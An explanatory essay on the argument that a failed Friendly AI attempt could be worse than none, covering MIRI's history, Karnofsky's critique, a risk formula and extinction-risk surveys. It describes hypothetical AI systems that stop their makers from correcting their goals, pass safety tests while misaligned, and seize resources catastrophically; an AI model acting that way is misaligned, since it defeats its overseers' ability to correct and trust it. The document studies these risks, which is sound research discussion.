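# The Argument That a Failed Attempt at Friendly AI Is Worse Than None

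## Friendly AI and the origin of the worry about failed attempts

Friendly AI is a name from the early 2000s for an artificial intelligence far more capable than people, whose goals reliably lead to outcomes good for humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, brought the term into use. In 2000 he helped found a small charity, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), which set out to build such a system. An AI that capable could kill everyone if its goals came out wrong, so some critics came to suspect that an attempt that fell short could leave the world worse off than no attempt.

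### What people expected of the first superintelligence

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. This requirement applies to any system able to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, including one that has far surpassed human ability. He argued that designers could not rely on the AI staying unintelligent or believing something false, because such measures might work well for a while and would then fail utterly. He also said they should assume that nobody could hold the AI back by force. Friendliness would therefore depend entirely on the AI's own goals, but Yudkowsky acknowledged that there was little agreement on what those should be, writing that twenty futurists would give twenty different answers. His own rough summary was an end to involuntary pain, death, coercion and stupidity, which he meant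 for human readers and not as something a young AI could understand.

In the same work he wrote that success could do unlimited good, depending on how powerful the AI was, and that failure could do unlimited harm. A team that makes its AI more capable increases both the benefit of getting the goals right and the harm of getting them wrong.

An unfriendly AI is an equally capable system whose goals lead to catastrophe, whether or not its builders intended harm. The usual example among Yudkowsky's readers was an AI whose goals have nothing to do with people, such as maximising the number of paperclips, rather than the machine that hates its makers, which films of the period had taught people to picture. In a version from Yudkowsky's 2001 text, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. The AI converts the whole solar system into computing hardware to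 work on it, including the material people live on, and humanity dies as a result.

The worry also drew on the idea of an intelligence explosion, which is older than the institute. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in a review for newcomers, cite discussions that go back through the statistician I. J. Good to Alan Turing. The argument is that designing AI is itself intellectual work, so a machine that does it better than people can design a better machine or improve itself, and the improved version is better still at the next round. Whether ability keeps growing faster depends on what Yudkowsky later called returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much new thinking ability a system gains when it uses its present ability to develop faster hardware or better algorithms. Ability rises sharply if each round of improvement makes a larger one possible, but levels off if the returns shrink quickly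 enough.

Yudkowsky expected the first of these, and expected it to happen fast. In 2001 he cited self-improvement, the ease of adding hardware, and transistors that switch much faster than neurons fire. In 2008 he added that a processor running at two billion steps a second performs about 10^15 steps in a week and about 10^19 in a century. He called this range of four powers of ten a narrow window, and thought the explosion, if it came at all, would probably happen at a speed people would regard as fast. A rise that took two years, or about 10^17 steps, would support his argument as well as one that took a week. People used the term "hard takeoff" for a rise that left humans no time to react.

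This is why so many of the people involved expected one system to decide the outcome. If ability compounds this quickly, the first project to start improving might be too far ahead to catch before the second had begun, and nobody else would be able to correct it. Even then, the economist Robin Hanson disputed this with Yudkowsky in a long series of blog posts, later collected as a book, mainly over whether a single project could get so far ahead of all the others. Hanson opened on 12 November 2008 with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help it make better tools, and asked whether an investor should believe that it would outgrow the rest of the economy.

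Yudkowsky also thought the first system would normally come from researchers with shallow insight, who would build an AI that could improve itself haphazardly. Its changes would make it more capable overall, but its values might drift as the changes accumulated. Eventually it would become clever enough to modify itself without further drift, and its values would then stay fixed permanently. On this account, a team cannot learn from a failed launch, because the world would be stuck with whatever goals the system had by then.

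Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had praised *Creating Friendly AI* in print when it appeared, summarized the argument as an outsider in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010). He described two steps: an advanced AI without a provably Friendly design will probably have a hard takeoff, and its mind will then probably be among the vast majority of possible minds that do not fit "complex, fragile" human values. Goertzel agreed that the conclusion follows from these premises, but he did not accept the premises.

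### From a rush to a halt

Yudkowsky at first favored building AI quickly. In early 1999, at nineteen, he told the Extropians mailing list, a forum for technological optimists, that humanity had no more than a 30% chance of survival. He feared nanotechnology, either as weapons or as self-replicating machines that consume everything, and expected the catastrophe between 2003 and 2015. Without a transhuman intelligence very soon, he wrote, "we're dead meat". His own AI project, Elisson, might produce one by 2006 on the most optimistic estimate. He explained that this was why he was not picky about what kind of Singularity (the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence) he would accept.

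The institute inherited the timetable, and in October 2000 it announced on its website that it seriously intended to build a true general intelligence. It expected the system to pass the human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, and said that its own design would be friendly to humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also argued for speed in 2002, on the grounds that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway and that having it early would help with other dangers.

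The case for rushing works only if the world is already in terrible danger without the attempt. Yudkowsky badly overestimated that danger, since 2015 passed without a nanotechnological war. If he had built what he proposed, he would have risked everyone's lives to avoid a war that did not happen.

Yudkowsky came to see the gamble himself, though by a different route. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) dates the change to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and asked what they would really have done. He thought it would flatter him to say that he had almost destroyed the world, since the plans were barely coherent, but that it would excuse him to say he had never had any code to run. He compared his proposal to a plan to build a gun, load it, put it to his head and pull the trigger, and he thought he deserved no credit for having been unable to carry it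 out.

He wanted to understand how he had missed it. He had known for years that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, but he had still believed that a superintelligence would be too smart to be corrupted. Even after he took up Friendly AI as a problem, failure did not feel possible to him, much as a crash does not feel possible to a teenager who skips the seat belt. He had written careful arguments for going ahead at full speed, and had even allowed for a fundamental mistake. But he had not recognized that "Nature was allowed to kill me", however good his reasons and however diligently he had followed the rules. He decided to stop, and to go no further until he positively knew that it was safe.

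The essay is limited evidence because it is one man's account of his own thinking, written six years after the event, and nobody can check what the 1997 design would have done, since it was never built. It still matters for every later version of the worry because it documents that a sincere builder, who thought about the risks more than almost anyone at the time, was wrong about his own plan for years and had arguments ready for why he didn't need to stop.

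*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* also addresses the builder's standard reply that if the careful team delays, a careless one will finish first. Yudkowsky admitted that he used to say this too. He had come to think people said it because they could vividly imagine a rival's headline but not their own mistake followed by "six billion thuds". In his view, a project could be better than all its rivals and still kill everyone.

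Shane Legg, who would co-found the AI company DeepMind two years later, was not persuaded. In the comments under the essay, he described Yudkowsky's plan as finding an extremely robust solution to Friendliness and only then building a powerful AI, and he called it risky in practice. He wrote that people who work on Friendliness without a concrete design will probably miss important things. He also expected solving Friendliness to take longer than it would take somebody to build a powerful AI, so a team that insisted on this order was unlikely to be first. Another reader answered that there is no point in arriving sooner unless you know that your plan leads somewhere good. That is sound advice for a team deciding whether to launch its own AI, but it doesn't resolve Legg's objection, because other teams would keep working while the careful team waited.

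In practice the institute did hold off. Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records that when Karnofsky discussed strategy with the institute's leaders in October 2013, Yudkowsky said his next task was to write up open problems in Friendly AI, and colleagues were organising workshops and working on mathematical logic. So the "attempt" that critics had in mind in these years was mostly theory and persuasion, with a launch at some indefinite point in the future.

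### The first statements of the worry

Once donors started looking at the institute, outsiders began to ask whether it might do harm. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote on its blog in June 2010 that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off, but he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors. That August a reader, Ian Turner, asked in the comments what would happen if the institute itself caused the end of life.

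A better-known version comes from a telephone call on 10 May 2011. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) is an edited paraphrase of the call, so the wording may not be exactly what the speakers used. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, was defending the institute. He put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster in double digits and compared his state of mind to that of a man with a terminal disease. "To me it's as though we're trying to defuse a bomb," he said. He thought doing nothing was much worse than building safety tools too early.

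Dario Amodei, a physicist by training who co-founded the AI company Anthropic ten years later, was also on the call. He doubted the bomb analogy because he thought it required more understanding of the situation than people had. There might be no bomb, or it might look very different from what anyone expected, and the steps people took to defuse it might turn out to be "the ones most likely to set off the bomb".

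That last remark was weaker than a prediction, though it can read like one in hindsight. Amodei had just told the others his leading guess, which was that the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI would not apply at all to what actually happened. He offered the backfire as one possibility among several and did not explain how it would happen. Karnofsky then used the bomb analogy to make a milder complaint, that the work might be useless rather than harmful. If none of us knows anything about bombs, he argued, and a bomb squad may or may not be on its way, our ideas probably won't help the squad, and we should spend our energy on other problems.

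Tallinn replied that intelligence had already transformed the planet once, that the burden of proof therefore lay with those who called the institute's work useless, and that "we should be doing everything we can". This answers Karnofsky's point better than it answers Amodei's, because if some of the things we can do might set off the bomb, then whether to do everything is the point in dispute.

Within the community, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, argued in comments on the forum LessWrong from 2011 on that research on Friendly AI might itself raise the risk of an unfriendly one. He feared that a proof of safety might turn out to be wrong after launch, as security proofs in cryptography have. He also asked what level of talent a team would need before its attempt to build a Friendly AI did more expected good than harm. He put this question to a correspondent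 who had just observed that the Manhattan Project had 21 present or future Nobel laureates, and that much work remained before anyone could recruit a credibly strong team for Friendly AI. Dai was assuming that an attempt below some level of competence would do more expected harm than good, which the institute's supporters seldom said openly.

The dispute became public and detailed in May 2012, when Karnofsky (2012) published a long critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, had read a draft and conceded that its complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never answered in clear writing. In the first objection, Karnofsky estimated that even a carefully checked Friendly AI would have a more than 90% chance of leading to a bad outcome. In a discussion thread on that objection, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection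 1* (2012), a commenter who had doubted for years that anyone could prove an AI Friendly added what they called a relatively minor point, that "a bungled attempt at Friendliness might be worse than none".

The reason given was that the AI could regard the attempt as a continuing threat, depending on how people went about it. This does not require an AI with feelings such as resentment, and Yudkowsky had spent a whole chapter in 2001 warning readers against projecting retaliation and rebellion onto machines. A system might end up with the wrong goals while its makers are still trying to install the right ones. If they succeed, its present goals will go unfulfilled, so a system that pursues those goals has a reason to stop its makers. An AI whose makers leave its goals alone does not have that particular reason.

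The commenter did not press this very hard. When another reader asked how likely an AI was to see a bungled attempt as a threat, compared with other things people might do, the commenter called the likelihood "fairly low", because the first AIs would probably not come from people trying to guarantee Friendliness. The commenter added that the risk could be much bigger if a believer in Friendly AI rushed to finish before another team. The questioner still thought that Friendliness research hardly figured among the things that might make a powerful AI feel threatened. Elsewhere in the same thread, people were already worrying that an AI that came close to Friendliness could produce a world worse than a dead one.

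Researchers now speak of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, and they say "misaligned" where the institute used to say "unfriendly". MIRI's *The Problem*, its 2025 introduction to the subject, presents AI simply as an extinction threat. Friendly AI corresponds to a fully aligned superintelligence, but it is a stricter standard than alignment in this sense, since a system could do exactly what its users intend and still bring about something terrible for everyone else.

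## The argument stated exactly, with its arithmetic

"A failed attempt at Friendly AI is worse than none" compares two worlds. In one, a particular team tries to build a Friendly AI and falls short. In the other, that team never tries, and everyone else carries on as they would have anyway. "None" means no attempt by this team, so other people may still build a powerful AI. If it meant that nobody builds one, the claim would be almost self-evident, since a world without powerful AI has no unfriendly one in it.

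### Four claims in one slogan

People who say this may mean any of four things, and evidence for one of them can leave the others untouched.

The simplest way for a failed attempt to be worse than none is for it to produce an unfriendly AI. The team finishes its system and switches it on, and the system's goals turn out to be wrong. Karnofsky had this in mind in 2012. In the passage that opens *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1*, he supposed that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the institute's argument that its AI would be Friendly. He still expected disaster, because complex plans usually fail when the planners get no feedback along the way.

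Another claim is that a failed Friendly AI is worse than an indifferent one. An AI whose goals concern only paperclips kills everyone. An AI designed around human beings, but slightly wrong, might keep people alive in conditions that none of them would choose. A commenter in the same thread gave a universe without minds a value of zero, and argued that the institute was making that outcome less likely and an outcome below zero more likely. Both changes can happen even if the attempt lowers the overall chance of an unfriendly AI.

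Partial success can also make an error in the AI's goals harder to detect. If an AI misbehaves badly in testing, its makers will presumably switch it off. An AI with mostly the right goals may pass the same tests, in which case its makers launch it and discover the remaining error only once it is too powerful to correct. Wei Dai's fear of a mistaken safety proof is an example, because the proof would lead a cautious team to launch an AI that they would otherwise not have launched.

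Finally, a team can do harm without launching anything, if its work helps others build an unfriendly AI. It might publish ideas that make any AI more capable, or attract people to the field who care less about safety. Karnofsky made a version of this complaint too. He thought an AI built as a tool was safer than an agent acting on its own, and that the institute was increasing the risk by encouraging people to focus on agents.

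The complaint that a poor project wastes money and talent is weaker and doesn't belong with these four. Karnofsky made this kind of complaint in his 2011 remarks about the bomb squad. A project that achieves nothing leaves the danger unchanged, so it is no worse than no project. It may well be worse than some other use of the money, but that is a comparison between two projects.

### A simple formula for the risk

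A little arithmetic shows how much depends on what other people are doing. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Let q be the background risk, which is the probability that others build an unfriendly AI if the team never makes its attempt. If the team does try, it finishes first with probability r. A team that finishes first has a Friendly AI with probability s and an unfriendly one with probability 1 − s. If the team doesn't finish first, the world faces the risk from everyone else. Call that risk q′ and not q, because the team's work may have changed what the others do. The total risk with the attempt is then

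r(1 − s) + (1 − r)q′

and the attempt makes the world more dangerous whenever this comes to more than q.

Suppose for the moment that the team has no influence on anyone else, so that q′ = q. Subtracting q from the total leaves

r[(1 − s) − q]

which is negative exactly when 1 − s is smaller than q. So the attempt helps if the team is less likely to fail than the world is to go wrong without it, and otherwise it does harm. The chance of finishing first affects only the size of the effect. An outsider and a front-runner with the same s should reach the same verdict about whether to try, although much more depends on the front-runner getting it right.

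In all three cases below, the team has a 20% chance of finishing first (r = 0.2) and a 10% chance of success if it does (s = 0.1), which is about what Karnofsky's estimate implies.

| Risk without the attempt (q) | Others' risk after it (q′) | Total risk with the attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.18 + 0.76 = 0.94 | −0.01 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.42 | +0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.18 + 0.776 = 0.956 | +0.006 |

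A team that fails nine times in ten does a little good if q, the background risk of disaster from others, is 0.95, but a great deal of harm if q is 0.30. The benefit in the first case is one percentage point, and the harm in the second is twelve. Someone unsure which value is right would therefore have to be more than 92% confident in 0.95 before the attempt looked worthwhile on average.

The last case adds spillover, the effect of the team's work on how soon and how safely others build powerful AI. If the work raises the others' risk by two percentage points, a small benefit becomes a small harm, and the break-even point is a rise of only 1.25 points. The others finish first four times out of five, so even a small increase in their risk can outweigh the benefit of the team's own AI. Spillover can also be good. With q at 0.30, the team would break even if its research cut the others' risk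 in half, to 0.15.

For a group that will never launch anything, r is zero and the formula reduces to q′, so the group does good or harm only through other people. The institute was close to this position in 2013, so its donors could learn rather little from Karnofsky's 90% about the effect of their money at the time.

### Whether others would build it anyway

The standard reply to Karnofsky appears in the thread on his first objection. A defender of the institute agreed that Friendliness is hard and that even the most dedicated team might get it wrong, but said that not trying was worse, "because then you almost certainly get uFAI" (unfriendly AI). This puts q close to 1. If q is exactly 1, any team with any chance of success ought to try. If q is 0.95, a team needs only slightly more than a 5% chance of success, so even a team with Karnofsky's 90% failure rate ought to try.

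The background risk is the chance that anyone else builds such an AI multiplied by the chance that theirs is unfriendly if they do. A critic who thinks a careful team would fail 90% of the time can hardly expect careless teams to do better with the same kind of machine. If careless teams also fail at least 90% of the time, a background risk of 30% means that the chance of anyone else building one is at most a third. A critic who thinks others will probably build one therefore has to argue that their machines would be of a safer kind, as Karnofsky did with his tools.

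Two commenters on LessWrong worked through much of this in another exchange. One of them objected that people who set out to build a general AI that improves itself without human help are building in the very features they suspect of being dangerous. The other restated the objection as

P(Fail | FAI-attempt) > P(Fail | no FAI-attempt)

where an attempt meant that the team had built and deployed an AI it believed to be Friendly. Yudkowsky had argued that a powerful AI which isn't Friendly is almost certain to end badly. If so, the second commenter reasoned, the right-hand side is just the chance that somebody else builds one, and the attempt is the greater danger only if the careful team is more likely to fail than the rest of the world is to build. This is the condition above, with 1 − s on the left and q on the right.

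The objector tried again, supposing that the world already has N projects, each of which might almost succeed and so might kill everyone. A well-meaning newcomer makes it N + 1. The other commenter answered that one more project adds less to the danger as N grows, while any help it can give the eventual winner does not shrink.

They seem to have pictured different races. If the first AI settles everything, as Yudkowsky expected, a new project can win only by keeping another from winning. If many powerful AIs can coexist and any of them can cause the catastrophe, each project adds to the total risk. In the 95% case, if the team adds a separate 18% chance of disaster, the total becomes 1 − (0.05 × 0.82), or about 0.96, so the attempt makes things worse even when the background risk is already that high. A Friendly AI reduces the danger in such a world only if it can stop the unfriendly ones.

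### Goertzel's objection

In his essay of 29 October 2010, Ben Goertzel challenged the premise that AI without proven Friendliness probably means doom. He had a stake in the question because he was building his own general AI, OpenCog, which the institute had helped to fund in 2008. Commenters on his blog had said they hoped it would fail so that it didn't kill everybody.

He complained that he could find no clear statement of the argument and had to construct one himself. In the copy of the essay on the website of IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, he took the premises one at a time. He found it reasonably plausible that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would not be friendly to people. He doubted that human values were fragile, since they had changed over time and already took many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely until some system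 had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected the path to that level to be fairly gradual. He had no strong view on whether a takeoff would go well if the AI seemed friendly but nobody had proved it. He wanted to build early systems, study how they behaved, and decide then.

Goertzel denied that anyone had shown q to be close to 1, and he declined to give his own estimate. He thought the institute's supporters had moved from "this could happen" to "this will probably happen" without an argument for the second claim.

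Goertzel was also unconvinced that anyone could prove a real AI safe. A proof would depend on present-day physics, which may change, and on a precise definition of friendliness, which nobody has. He strongly suspected that any highly intelligent system running on a realistic amount of hardware would be somewhat unpredictable. If he was right, a team that relied on such a proof would have a low s while q might be moderate, and those are the conditions in which an attempt does the most harm. Goertzel did not draw this conclusion himself. He worried more that fear would keep people from building AI that could cure diseases.

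Fifteen years later, in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel made the same objection to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. He now granted the point about random minds but thought it irrelevant, because nobody would pick a mind at random. He expected developers to start from some version of human values and assign the system to serve at least some people. Training had successfully shaped how language models behave, and he took this as a hint that machines can learn values.

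This answers the premise about random minds well, but is weaker against the premise that values are fragile, so that an AI with roughly human values may still not be close enough. Here he relies mostly on the observation that more intelligent animals tend to show broader compassion, but mammals evolved under conditions that no AI developer is reproducing.

In the same essay, Goertzel also argued for attempting, because if people treat beneficial AI as impossible, they leave the field to those who don't care about safety at all. This is the old reply to Karnofsky. Goertzel never believed the predictions of doom, but people who do believe them also use this reply. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the company's people think "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance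 AI "could kill all humans"*.

That is a departing employee's description, and Anthropic might put it differently. The argument is also incomplete, because irresponsible rivals make q high, but Anthropic's own chance of failure must still be lower than q. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote the next day that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

### Estimates of the background risk in 2025 and 2026

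Hardly anyone has published an estimate of q. People usually estimate the danger from AI in the world as it is, with safety teams already working, which corresponds to the total with the attempt. Someone who says 10% might think the figure would be 30% or 5% without those teams. The published numbers are still the best guide to how much people disagree.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports how 1,321 AI researchers answered a 2023 survey question about human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. If q is 5%, a team has to be more than 95% sure of success before its attempt does any good, but if q is 70%, it only has to be more than 30% sure.

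AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has defended it against the suspicion that worried researchers were more likely to reply. According to its *FAQ* (2025), respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5%, and other wordings of the question produced medians of 5% or 10%. These results are reassuring about bias but less so about the respondents' expertise, and AI Impacts advises readers to treat the answers as rough estimates.

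Some survey questions come closer to measuring part of q. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey question that assumed somebody builds an AI able to outperform people at every task, and 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median estimate was 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These estimates include disasters far less severe than extinction, but they leave out a future in which people survive and have permanently lost control.

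The question worded most closely to q was asked of a much less representative group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, which used a version of the researchers' question that specified "unimpeded" advances in AI. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. People who attend an event on AI risk are probably more worried than most, and AI had advanced a good deal in the two years between the surveys. But if the extra word accounts for much of the gap, the usual surveys understate q considerably, and nobody has yet asked the same group both versions of the question.

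Individual experts' estimates of the chance of doom cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compiles a list, largely from secondary sources, that starts below 0.01% with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and ends at 99.9% with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Karnofsky's estimate is 50%, and Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, gives 10–25%. If q were 25%, the top of Amodei's range, Anthropic would need a better than 75% chance of success to justify its own attempt. Some people on the list count only extinction as "doom", while others include a permanent loss of power.

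The estimates that circulated after Coxon's resignation were no closer together. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, thought 10% was not unreasonable but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Soares told Scripps News that the most likely outcome was that everyone would die (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*).

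Language models' answers vary far less than people's. Kauk asked 241 models the survey question and got a median of 10%, with nine in ten answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect published polls and other human writing, in which case their similarity is no evidence about q.

Several critics reject the high numbers. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, say they looked in Yudkowsky and Soares's book for evidence that everyone will die and found none. They have a stake in the answer, because they run an AI company, Mechanize, whose critics accuse it of helping to destroy the world. Their complaint is equally fair against anyone certain of doom or of safety, but a team deciding whether to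 make an attempt still has to use some value of q, tested or not.

The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, gives a more specific reason for doubt. He argues that today's systems improve parts of their own machinery under human direction, which is very different from self-sustaining improvement. This is a reason to doubt a runaway explosion, but a weaker reason to doubt a high q, because human engineers at companies could also reach a superintelligence by improving their systems themselves, with AI helping.

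Yudkowsky puts both probabilities at extremes. He is above 95% on the list, and he also holds that anyone who builds a superhuman AI with present methods will kill everyone, however careful they are. So q is close to 1 and s is close to 0, which makes 1 − s and q almost equal, and one more attempt barely changes anything. He has therefore turned to trying to stop everybody from building it, and in 2023 he called for air strikes on data centers in countries that break limits on computing power.

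### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats every unfriendly AI as equally bad, so it leaves out the claim that a near miss is worse than an indifferent AI. Someone who accepts that claim would have to weight the team's failures more heavily than other people's, and might oppose an attempt even if it lowers the total risk.

It also does not account for time. An attempt that brings the same catastrophe forward by thirty years leaves the total risk unchanged but takes thirty years of life from everyone. Delay also does harm. If a good AI would have cured the diseases of old age, people die of them while waiting for a safe one, a point Goertzel made using his grandmother as the example.

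A team can often raise r or s by lowering the other, but the formula treats them as independent. A team that skips tests is more likely to finish first but less likely to succeed, and how much testing it skips will depend on how close it thinks its rivals are.

Most importantly, the formula assumes that a team which finishes will launch. A team that discovers its AI is unfriendly can keep it switched off, and the outcome then depends on what the others do. Suppose the team catches a fraction d of its failures before switching the system on. The first term of the formula, r(1 − s), becomes r(1 − s)(1 − d + dq′), which is smaller whenever q′ is below 1. In the case where q and q′ are both 0.30, the attempt stops doing harm once d reaches about 0.95.

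## Whether builders can tell that an attempt has failed

How often a team launches a flawed AI in the belief that it is sound depends on how good its checks are. A check that catches nine flawed designs in ten sounds reassuring. But suppose that only one design in ten is Friendly, as in the earlier examples, and that the check never rejects a Friendly one by mistake. With d again as the fraction of flawed designs that the team catches, the chance that a design which passes is really Friendly is

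0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9(1 − d))

| Share of flawed designs caught (d) | Chance that a design which passes is Friendly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 53% |
| 0.99 | 92% |
| 0.999 | 99% |

Suppose one design in ten is Friendly, and a review passes every Friendly design but catches nine in ten flawed ones. A design that passes then has about an even chance of being Friendly. To be 99% sure, a team would need a review that misses about one flawed design in 900. These numbers are illustrative, but this is why someone who thinks Friendliness is very hard takes little comfort from a careful review.

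### A safety argument that 100 experts have checked

In May 2012, Karnofsky estimated a more than 90% chance of disaster from a design whose safety argument the institute considered airtight and 100 experts had already checked. If those experts would stop even half of all flawed designs, a failure rate that high among the designs that passed means that only about one in nineteen of the designs reviewed was Friendly. Karnofsky seems to have thought the odds were roughly that poor, since he wrote that designing a Friendly goal was probably beyond even the best team of people.

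Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the number. Instead, the passage that opens *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* lists possible errors. The programmers might have good values in mind but write them down wrongly. They might write them down correctly, but the values themselves might be catastrophic in a way that nobody had foreseen. Or the goals might be fine but the AI's picture of the world mistaken, in a way that shows only after the AI has made large changes to its surroundings. No reviewer could catch that last kind of error by watching the AI beforehand, because the behavior that would reveal it wouldn't have happened yet.

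Karnofsky worried more broadly about the lack of feedback. Engineers get most things right by building them, watching them fail and trying again. The team in his scenario gets one try and stakes everything on a complicated theory that no experiment has tested.

A reader in the same thread protested that nobody had proposed to skip testing, which would be "a very silly thing to do". That objection to the scenario is fair, but it answers only part of the worry. Testing a weak or confined AI shows how it behaves under those conditions, but the team has to decide about one that will be powerful and unconfined. Another commenter expected several generations of AI that were much better than people at formal reasoning but did not improve themselves, and thought this would make a runaway failure less likely but still possible. AI has since arrived in generations, each widely used before the next,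 so builders now have far more feedback than Karnofsky imagined.

Karnofsky illustrated his fear with a comment by Wei Dai about cryptography. To prove that a scheme is secure, cryptographers define what an attacker can do and what counts as breaking the scheme, then prove that the scheme meets that definition. The proof can contain a mistake, or it can be correct but rest on a definition that leaves out something real attackers can do. Dai wrote that such mistakes were still occurring after decades of research on how to write the proofs and definitions. He expected a proof of Friendliness to be more error-prone, probably much more, and thought there would not be decades to refine the methods.

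Software can now check a mathematical proof line by line, which removes most of the danger that the proof is wrong. But the software confirms only that the conclusion follows from the definition. People must still judge whether the definition matches what they mean by a safe AI, and that was already the harder part of Dai's problem.

The analogy is imperfect because a hole in a cryptographic scheme does harm when somebody looks for it, while an AI with roughly the right goals might have no reason to look for holes in its makers' definition of safety. But an AI that pursues a badly written goal very effectively can exploit a hole without looking for it, because the goal is easiest to satisfy there. Cryptographers can also learn from a broken scheme that its proof was wrong and then replace the scheme, but a team that has launched a superintelligence may not get the same chance.

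### Stopping when safety is in doubt

Carl Shulman, a research fellow at the institute, thought a good team would notice that it could not meet the standard. He wrote that one of the main purposes of a small Friendly AI team was to have people who could actually stop and abandon a design they couldn't show to be safe, which Yudkowsky called "halt, melt, and catch fire". A team that treats every unproven design as a failure would have a d close to 1. But Shulman was describing a team for which everything else had also gone as well as possible.

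Dai quoted this in a 2013 post, *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, and asked how any team could reach such a standard. A design for a Friendly AI explicitly or implicitly takes positions on many philosophical questions, and the AI might then fix those positions permanently. Yet philosophers have almost never solved a significant problem so completely that they agree the answer is final. This argument takes an outside view, which means it relies on how similar efforts have fared rather than on the details of one's own plan. Dai took his test for when to use an outside view from Yudkowsky, who had recommended it for problems with similar causes, where people are usually too optimistic and unforeseen troubles are common.

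Dai told Yudkowsky he was afraid that "you'll solve them incorrectly while thinking that you've solved them correctly". He was not worried about a failure that only wasted donors' money. A team that wrongly believed it had succeeded would see no reason to stop.

Yudkowsky answered that other people's failures were weak evidence about whether he would fail. Philosophers who could not agree about free will seemed to him "entirely different sorts of creatures", who thought and worked in ways he would never consider. He also expected the true answers to take a page or less once the confusion was gone. One exception was Gary Drescher, who had reached the same solution to free will. Yudkowsky said he would be nervous if Drescher had then spent decades failing to solve another problem with the methods Yudkowsky meant to use.

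Almost anyone can escape an outside view by narrowing the comparison to one person, and Dai objected to this. He named the originators of utilitarianism, Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction (a mathematical theory of ideal prediction), who had all missed problems that others later found in their ideas. They are better comparisons than philosophers in general, since Yudkowsky built on the same kind of formal work. Dai also pointed out that Yudkowsky used to say he had solved metaethics, the question of what moral claims mean, and that Dai had written several posts explaining why he found the solution unsatisfactory. Yudkowsky's early AI plans, which he wrongly thought safe for years, are another good comparison.

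Another commenter thought the record of philosophy was misleading, because a philosophical question becomes science once somebody solves it. Dai replied that people had generally made progress on questions where they could check a proposed answer by a mathematical proof or an experiment. The questions about Friendliness did not seem to him to be checkable in this way. If he was right, the lack of feedback that troubled Karnofsky also explains why the philosophical part would be so hard to get right.

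Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disputed a different step, the claim that a good outcome requires solving these problems. In his view, builders could aim for an AI that does what people would choose if they thought for longer, or one that leaves its owners in control and able to correct it. Whether an AI did this would be a question of fact, though difficult to test. He also argued that there are usually many ways to achieve something, so it would be surprising if all of them required the same impossible step.

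Christiano asked for one example of a hard philosophical problem that people had to settle before human-level AI arrived. Dai said he couldn't give a single example, because each AI design raised its own problems. For Christiano's design, he asked what it would mean for people to remain in control when the AI inevitably influences their options and choices. He also observed that which security holes a program has is a factual question that is hard to test, and that the record of finding them is not encouraging.

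Christiano made the stronger case in this exchange on whether philosophy must come first. Dai could not show that every approach needs it, and AI companies have since trained useful systems without settling metaethics. But a team that skips the philosophy still has to find out whether its training produced the AI it wanted, and Dai's point about security holes applies to that task.

In another thread, *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, Shulman argued that designers can restrain an AI that is not vastly superhuman. Unlike with a human suspect, they can adjust its desires, run detailed tests on copies of it and read its internal states. They can also put such AIs to work on safety. If 10 to 50 people could solve the problem in under 50 years, he reasoned, 100 to 500 AIs running 1,200 times as fast could do it in less than a month, and each improvement in control would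 make it safe to use a somewhat more capable AI.

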